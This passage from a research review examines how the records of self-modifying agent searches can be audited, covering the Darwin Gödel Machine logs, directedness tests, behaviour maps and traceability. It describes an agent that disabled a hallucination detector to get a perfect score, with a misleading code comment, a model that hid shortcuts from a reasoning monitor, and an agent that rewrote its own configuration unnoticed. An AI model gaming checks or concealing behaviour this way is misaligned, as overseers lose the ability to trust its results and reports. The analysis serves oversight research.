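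The summary figures are easy to misread. GPT-5-Mini has a higher QD-score than GPT-OSS-20B because the search filled twice as many cells for it, although none of those cells passes the threshold for harm. The paper's text describes GPT-5-Mini as the model with the lowest QD-score, but the paper's own table contradicts this. GPT-5-Mini's average is 0.47 and its maximum is exactly 0.50, so a slightly lower threshold would change much of its map from safe to harmful. That maximum may also partly reflect how the judges score refusals, as well as how the model behaves.

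Empty cells can also mislead. A different search method filled 63.2% of GPT-OSS-20B's grid, so many of the blanks on the model's MAP-Elites map are places MAP-Elites failed to reach. Only 18.5% of the cells filled by the other method scored above 0.5, compared with 64.3% for MAP-Elites, so two maps of one model can give quite different impressions of how often it fails. Each cell also records the worst response found, at a setting where the model's answers vary from run to run, so it shows that a failure can happen but not how often.

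Mapping every variant in an archive this way would take a lot of computation. CycleQD's three archives can hold up to 675 models, so at 15,000 steps each, mapping them all would take about 10 million steps. An auditor could use less computation by mapping one model, then giving the few hundred prompts from its finished map to all the others. The auditor could then compare a merged model with its parents cell by cell and see where its behaviour had changed, but would miss any failure that the first model's prompts don't provoke.

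## What analyses of archive records reveal

Reading the records a search has already left takes very little computation. In Population-Centered Evolution, an agent read such records to write better edits. People can read them too, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs provide the best test so far of what they might learn. The logs cover six runs and list each variant's parent, the failure or goal that prompted the edit, the written proposal and the test results. They also include attempts that produced no working agent, which the archive leaves out.

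### Did edits repair the failures that prompted them?

Before most edits, a language model reads the log of one task the parent failed, the *target*, and proposes an improvement. If the log shapes the edit, the child should solve the target more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, calls this difference *directedness* and measures it in the logs.

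The measurement is fair because the search chose each target at random. If it had always chosen the failure that looked easiest to fix, targets would have improved more often than other failures even if the model ignored the log. Suppose a child solves four of 40 tasks that its parent failed. If the edit had nothing to do with the target, the target has a 4 in 40 chance of being one of the four, no matter how hard the tasks or how noisy the tests are. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück asked whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or regardless of it.

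The logs contain 145 edits that this test can use. Each targeted a task and produced a working child that the search tested on that task. If the edits were unrelated to their targets, the children would be expected to solve 16.4 of them, the sum of the chances for all 145. They solved 12, or 8.3%, compared with 11.6% of their parents' other failures. In the main SWE-bench run, none of the 23 children solved its target.

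Rong He judges the result with an *e-value*, which works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets, edit after edit, that the child will solve its target. For edit *m*, let *y* be 1 if the child solved the target and 0 if not, and let *q* be the share of the parent's retested failures that the child solved, counting the target. The e-value is

$$E = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{\lambda}\prod_{m}\big(1+\lambda\,(y_m-q_m)\big),$$

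where λ is the size of the bet, and the formula averages over 20 sizes between 0 and 1. In the example above, *q* is 0.1. A gambler with λ = 0.5 multiplies the stake by 1.45 if the child solved the target and by 0.95 if it didn't. If the edit ignored the target, these have chances of 10% and 90%, and the average is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. In a series of fair bets, the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20. An e-value of 20 is therefore evidence at the usual 5% level, and this holds even though earlier results influence which parents and tasks come up later.

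The e-value from the logs was 0.15. Because it is below 1, it provides no evidence for directedness, but it doesn't rule it out. Rong He estimates that a conventional test on the same edits would detect an advantage of 8 percentage points 89% of the time and one of 6 points 72% of the time. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed.

A useful edit can also have no directedness. If one flaw in the harness causes every failure, fixing it helps the target no more than the rest. The paper includes a simple model of this, which becomes simpler still with a few extra assumptions. Suppose an edit can reach the causes of a share *p* of the failures, that these failures divide equally among *K* causes, and that each edit removes one cause completely. The editor correctly identifies the target's cause with probability *a*, and otherwise picks one of the *K* causes at random. The target's advantage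 is then

$$a\,p\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

If failures have only one cause, even a perfect diagnosis gives no advantage. In the main SWE-bench run, about 17% of an agent's failures showed a recognisable problem with the harness, either an empty patch or an overflowing context. If those were the only failures an edit could fix, and the two problems were equally common, a perfect diagnosis would give an advantage of 8.5 points. A diagnosis that was right half the time would give an advantage of about 4 points, which the test would often fail to detect.

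The Darwin Gödel Machine's design also makes targeted edits less likely, because its proposals are meant to be general and the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. The test therefore shows that these edits weren't noticeably aimed at their targets, but not that the feedback was useless.

### How scores could rise anyway

A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The average gain was only 1.1 points, but individual edits varied widely, and a search that favours high scorers as parents can build on the lucky edits. To test whether this could be enough to raise scores, Rong He simulated searches in which the average edit had no effect. The simulated edits varied as much as the real ones were estimated to, and the search used the original rules to choose parents and admit children. Each version of the simulation ran 2,000 times.

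| SWE-bench run | Highest score observed | Median in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Selecting among edits that do no good on average is therefore enough to produce scores like the real ones. This may not be what happened, because the simulation takes its variation, noise and failure rates from the same runs it reproduces. The simulation also can't show how much the archive contributed, because Rong He assumed that edits made no real difference in the run without an archive, so the simulated score had almost no way to rise.

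The result changes how to read a family tree, which shows only which lines did well. A search that understood nothing about its failures could leave a tree in which the line from the starting agent to the best one looks like a series of discoveries, each prompted by a failure the system had understood.

Judging by the logs, letting agents edit themselves has a different benefit, which is that more attempts produce a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts succeeded when the parent edited its own code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every edit. Between the first and second halves of the run, the success rate rose from 43% to 55% with parents editing and fell from 42% to 23% with the starting agent editing, apparently because the starting agent had more and more trouble with code that had become different from its own. The gap was wider on Polyglot, at 75% against 23%.

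More working children give selection more candidates, which could explain some of the full method's lead in the original ablation. But Rong He found no sign that edits by better agents raised scores by more. The method is based on the assumption that a better programmer is a better mutation operator, but any such advantage appears in the logs only in how often the edits work. That benefit is also limited, because a search that starts with 43% working children can multiply their number by at most about 2.3.

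Looking only at the archive can also make written goals seem more effective than they are, because it leaves out failed attempts. On SWE-bench, the search sometimes replaced the target with a goal that its designers had written, such as reducing empty patches or avoiding overflowing contexts. Among the working children with at least 50 test results, all 14 with one of these two goals reduced the problem they were meant to reduce. But only 18% of attempts with the context goal produced a working child with that many results, compared with 40% of other attempts. When Rong He counted every attempt, the goals raised the chance of getting a working child with less of the problem by an estimated 10 and 3 percentage points, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

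### When feedback does direct repair

In separate experiments, small open models revised their own written instructions after seeing a failed question, their answer to it and the correct answer. Here the feedback did direct the edits. Of 27 working revisions by Qwen3-4B, 14 corrected the answer to the failed question, compared with 7.6 expected by chance.

The revisions nevertheless lowered the overall score by 19 points on average. They fixed 28% of the original failures but broke 31% of the correct answers, which were far more numerous. Over half of the broken answers failed on form, for example because the model had rewritten the line that kept answers short and then ran out of space. When Rong He planted false rules in the instructions, so that many failures shared a cause the model could edit, revisions raised the score by 5.4 points on average.

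A second experiment kept the target the same and varied which failure the model saw. It also included an agent that answered questions about a shop by writing small programs, and the editor could change this agent's code. The table shows how often the edit repaired the target when the editor could change only the part of the instructions or code most relevant to the target.

| Failure shown to the editor | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Tool-using agent |
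|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 69% | 35% | 56% |
| Another failure of the same kind | 41% | 32% | 54% |
| A failure of a different kind | 31% | 29% | 17% |

Averaged over these edits and others that could rewrite everything, showing Qwen3-4B the target failure instead of a similar one raised its repair rate by 20 percentage points (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not significant. For the tool-using agent, the target and a similar failure worked equally well because failures of the same kind often shared a bug. Both worked far better than an unrelated failure.

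Directed repair also didn't determine how well longer searches performed. When the instructions contained a planted rule, three methods each gained between 13 and 15 points on new questions over eight steps: a loop that rewrote all the instructions, a loop that edited one part at a time, and the prompt optimiser GEPA. None of them gained noticeably without a planted rule.

Several differences could explain why these experiments showed directed edits and the logs did not. In the experiments, the editors saw the failure directly, the tasks were short, and the instructions were easy to rewrite. The evidence from the logs is also narrow, because it comes from one system with models from 2024 and 2025, and most of the Polyglot children had results on only ten tasks. Newer editors might well make more directed edits than the logs show.

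### How far to trust an edit's stated reason

A lineage archive can store the proposal behind each edit, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's proposals are a weak guide to what the edits were for. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures, from two software projects and two parents, led to the same proposal to let the agent change a few lines of a file without rewriting the whole file. The proposal is sensible, but a model could have suggested it without reading any of the three logs.

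To measure this more broadly, Rong He compared the text of each proposal with the text of its target failure and of another failure chosen at random. In the main run, the proposal was closer to its own target 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if proposals were unrelated to their targets. In the first experiment with Qwen3-4B, where revisions were actually directed, the figure was 90%.

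A stated reason can also be false. One planted rule required Qwen3-4B to write counts in words, so it answered "five" when the correct answer was "5". In six of 12 cases, the model's diagnosis was that it had failed to follow this rule, although it had followed it exactly. None of the 12 revisions solved the problem, and two made the rule stricter. When the planted rule was instead to round results to the nearest ten, the model usually correctly identified the problem as rounding without being asked to, and those revisions worked. The paper attributes the classification of the diagnoses to an AI assistant in one place and to Rong He in another, but it quotes examples of both kinds of diagnosis.

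An edit can succeed for a reason unrelated to the failure shown to the model. For some edits in the second experiment, Qwen3-4B could change only the arithmetic instructions, which contained a planted rule, but was shown a failure from another subject. These edits still corrected 65% of the wrong answers that the rule caused on new questions, compared with 8% when the model was shown the same failures but rewrote all the instructions. Restricting the edit to the arithmetic instructions helped more than showing the failure did, so an explanation based on that failure would have misidentified the cause of the improvement.

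An auditor should therefore treat a proposal as a hypothesis and look for results that would test it. Rong He recommends recording, for each edit, whether the child solved the target, how many of the parent's other failures it solved, and how many correct answers it lost. If the search also chooses its targets at random, anyone can repeat the directedness test later with almost no extra work. But because the test averages over many edits, it can suggest that a system's explanations are generally unreliable without showing which ones are wrong.

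### A perfect score from a disabled detector

A case in the appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper shows what the record of a single edit can establish. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents, sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text instead of using the tool, and reported that tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 150 iterations to find an agent that avoided this. The agents' code placed special markers in the log whenever they used a real tool. A hidden function checked whether the model's own text also contained the markers, which would mean it was imitating the log.

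The best agent that did not game the detector scored 1.67 out of 2. Another agent scored 2.0 after two edits without solving the problem. Its second edit violated an explicit instruction by stopping the agent from writing the markers that the detector looked for.

The stored edit is good evidence of what went wrong. It shows which lines removed the markers and in which generation, and the parent is still available for comparison. The paper prints the edit but doesn't report what first made the researchers suspicious, so the archive may only have helped explain a problem they had already noticed. The search would have continued to rank this agent highest.

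A comment in the new code accurately describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers" but omits its consequence, so the comment would not have alerted an auditor to the problem. Flagging every edit to the logging code would not have isolated the problem either, because the line leading to the honest agent also began with changes to logging.

Because the agent's own code wrote the log, the edit also altered the evidence that later readers would depend on. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when they did not hide it. Hiding it was not enough, because the detector relied on markers that an agent could remove. To keep its records trustworthy, a search needs to write them with code that its variants cannot edit.

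### Graphs of code and behaviour

Reading individual edits is practical for one suspicious agent, but not for hundreds of ordinary ones. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to plot a whole search in one graph. Each point is a program, lines join parents to children, and larger points have more children. The horizontal axis shows the order in which the search made them. The vertical axis shows a property that ordinary software can compute from the code, such as its length or a combination of structural features. A single line of descent appears as a chain, while a population appears as a branching tree.

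The paper applies this to systems in which a language model writes optimisation algorithms, including one called LLaMEA. Programs tended to get longer over a run, especially when GPT-4o wrote them. More complex programs scored better on two of the three types of problem but worse on the third, which was finding short routes between cities. Longer code takes an auditor more time to check, whether or not it scores better.

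Programs by different models also formed separate groups, which van Stein and colleagues call "fingerprints" and see as a reason to use several models. This grouping is evidence only that the programs differ in structure. In the study of competition problems discussed earlier, programs by different models often used the same algorithms, and such programs could look far apart in a graph of code features because the models have different coding styles.

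The graphs can also fail to show important differences. The paper acknowledges that a badly tuned program and a well-tuned one can have the same structural features. Raising an agent's retry limit from 1 to 9, the example from the first section, would not move the agent's point on the graph.

Records of behaviour can reveal such changes. In *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025) stored every point that each algorithm produced by LLaMEA tried while looking for the minimum of a test function. From these records they calculated measures of how widely the algorithm searched, how often it improved on its best result and how long it went without improving. They divided the space defined by five of these measures into small cubes. They then drew a line whenever LLaMEA's own search moved from one cube to another, to map its path through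 kinds of behaviour instead of kinds of code.

One study compared six versions of LLaMEA, running each five times with 100 algorithms per run. The best version kept a single current algorithm, replaced it only with a better one, and used two prompts, one asking for a simpler version and the other for something entirely different. A version that always asked for something different did poorly. The stored behaviour suggests this was because its algorithms rarely improved on their best result and stalled for long periods.

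The same two prompts did worse with a population of four than in a single-winner search. But the population didn't protect its best members and sometimes lost them. An archive would have kept them, so the result may not favour a single-winner search over an archive. Van Stein and colleagues suggest niches or a stored set of top algorithms as a next step. They also advise caution because they used one language model, small problems and only five runs per version.

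The maps depend heavily on the size of the cubes. The runs looked very diverse with small cubes because they hardly ever overlapped, but they seemed to converge with cubes ten times as wide because most of them joined into one connected network. Readers of any such map, including a MAP-Elites grid, need to know how its maker chose the divisions.

The search in *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) uses code features to direct edits, asking the language model to raise or lower a particular feature. The paper's graphs colour each line according to the request, so readers can easily check whether the child changed in the requested direction. Developers of coding agents could check tool calls or token use in a similar way if they stored each request with its result.

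### The dispute over traceability

Zhang and colleagues count the archive among their safety measures, describing it as a complete, auditable lineage of code changes and test results that lets people undo changes and analyse them afterwards. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are much less optimistic about *open-ended* systems, which keep producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from.

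Their definition makes the disagreement more precise. Let *M* with the subscript *t* be an observer who has seen everything the system produced up to time *t*, let *A* with the subscript *v* be what it produces at time *v*, and let *L* be the observer's error in predicting it. For any times *t* < *u*, there must be some later time *v* at which

$$\mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_u)] < \mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_v)],$$

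so an observer who stops learning at time *t* always meets something harder to predict. And for all *t* < *u* < *v*,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(M_u, A_v)] < \mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_v)],$$

so an observer who has seen more of the history predicts better. The second condition is an argument for keeping records and continuing to read them. The first is a warning that an auditor who approves the system once will fall behind.

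Sheth and colleagues nevertheless expect such systems to be hard to trace. Without a fixed goal, there may be no simple reason why the system produced one thing and not another. Early differences grow, so a second run soon diverges from the first, and investigators may be unable to recreate the feedback and internal states that led to a result. Investigators usually find a cause by changing one thing and watching what happens, but this is difficult when the change affects everything that follows.

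The Darwin Gödel Machine is only partly open-ended, because it works towards a fixed benchmark score. For a system of this kind, the logs are a good answer to part of the objection. An outsider used them to reconstruct which agents descended from which and to recalculate failure rates without repeating the search. The directedness test also avoids the problem of growing differences, because it compares tasks within one child and so doesn't require rerunning the search with one thing changed.

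The rest of the objection stands. Researchers can't recreate the exact runs from the logs, and if a search tests each agent only once, they can't tell a good edit from a lucky one. Zhang and colleagues accept that repeated self-modification could produce logic too complex for people to understand, citing Sheth and colleagues. A complete list of changes to such an agent would show where each line of code came from but might not help anyone predict what the agent will do.

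Records also help only if somebody reads them. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent on the OpenClaw platform that reportedly set up a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the resulting change in its behaviour for two weeks. The instructions were in a text file the whole time, so the change was missed mainly through inattention.

Suggested remedies include limiting how much complexity each step may add and requiring systems to write out their reasoning in ordinary language. A complexity limit could make a lineage easier to follow but might also rule out useful large changes. Written reasoning helps only if it continues to reflect the system's actual reasoning.

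### Penalties on written reasoning

A training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) accidentally gave Google a reason for doubt, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% during training, as measured by the frequency of related words. But the shortcuts did not become rarer, and features of the model's solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

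If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. The number of silent ones would have risen from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown an improvement. In a comparable run where the process that scored the model could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

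The same thing could happen in an archive that selects variants for readable explanations. If a search adds points for a clear, reassuring account of each edit, an agent can earn the same points by making simple, honest edits or by describing dubious ones well. The agent that removed the markers already had a harmless-sounding description, which would have earned it points under this rule. The archive might then fill with well-explained variants while the explanations became less reliable evidence of what the variants do.

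The analogy is loose. Google's result comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and it concerns a penalty on private reasoning rather than a reward for explanations written for other people. A search over harnesses also puts much less pressure on how the model writes than training does, because it chooses among perhaps a few hundred variants without changing the weights, while training adjusts the weights many times toward higher reward. Choosing variants for short or simple code differs further, because readers then check the code that runs.

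Even so, selection without training can make a measure less useful, as the less reliable top ratings in Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback suggest. The analogy is closest for systems such as *Evo²*, which use the results of earlier edits to retrain the model that writes new ones. If those results included a score for explanations, the model could learn to write higher-scoring explanations without making better edits. A search can avoid this by storing the explanations for auditors and leaving them out of the score.
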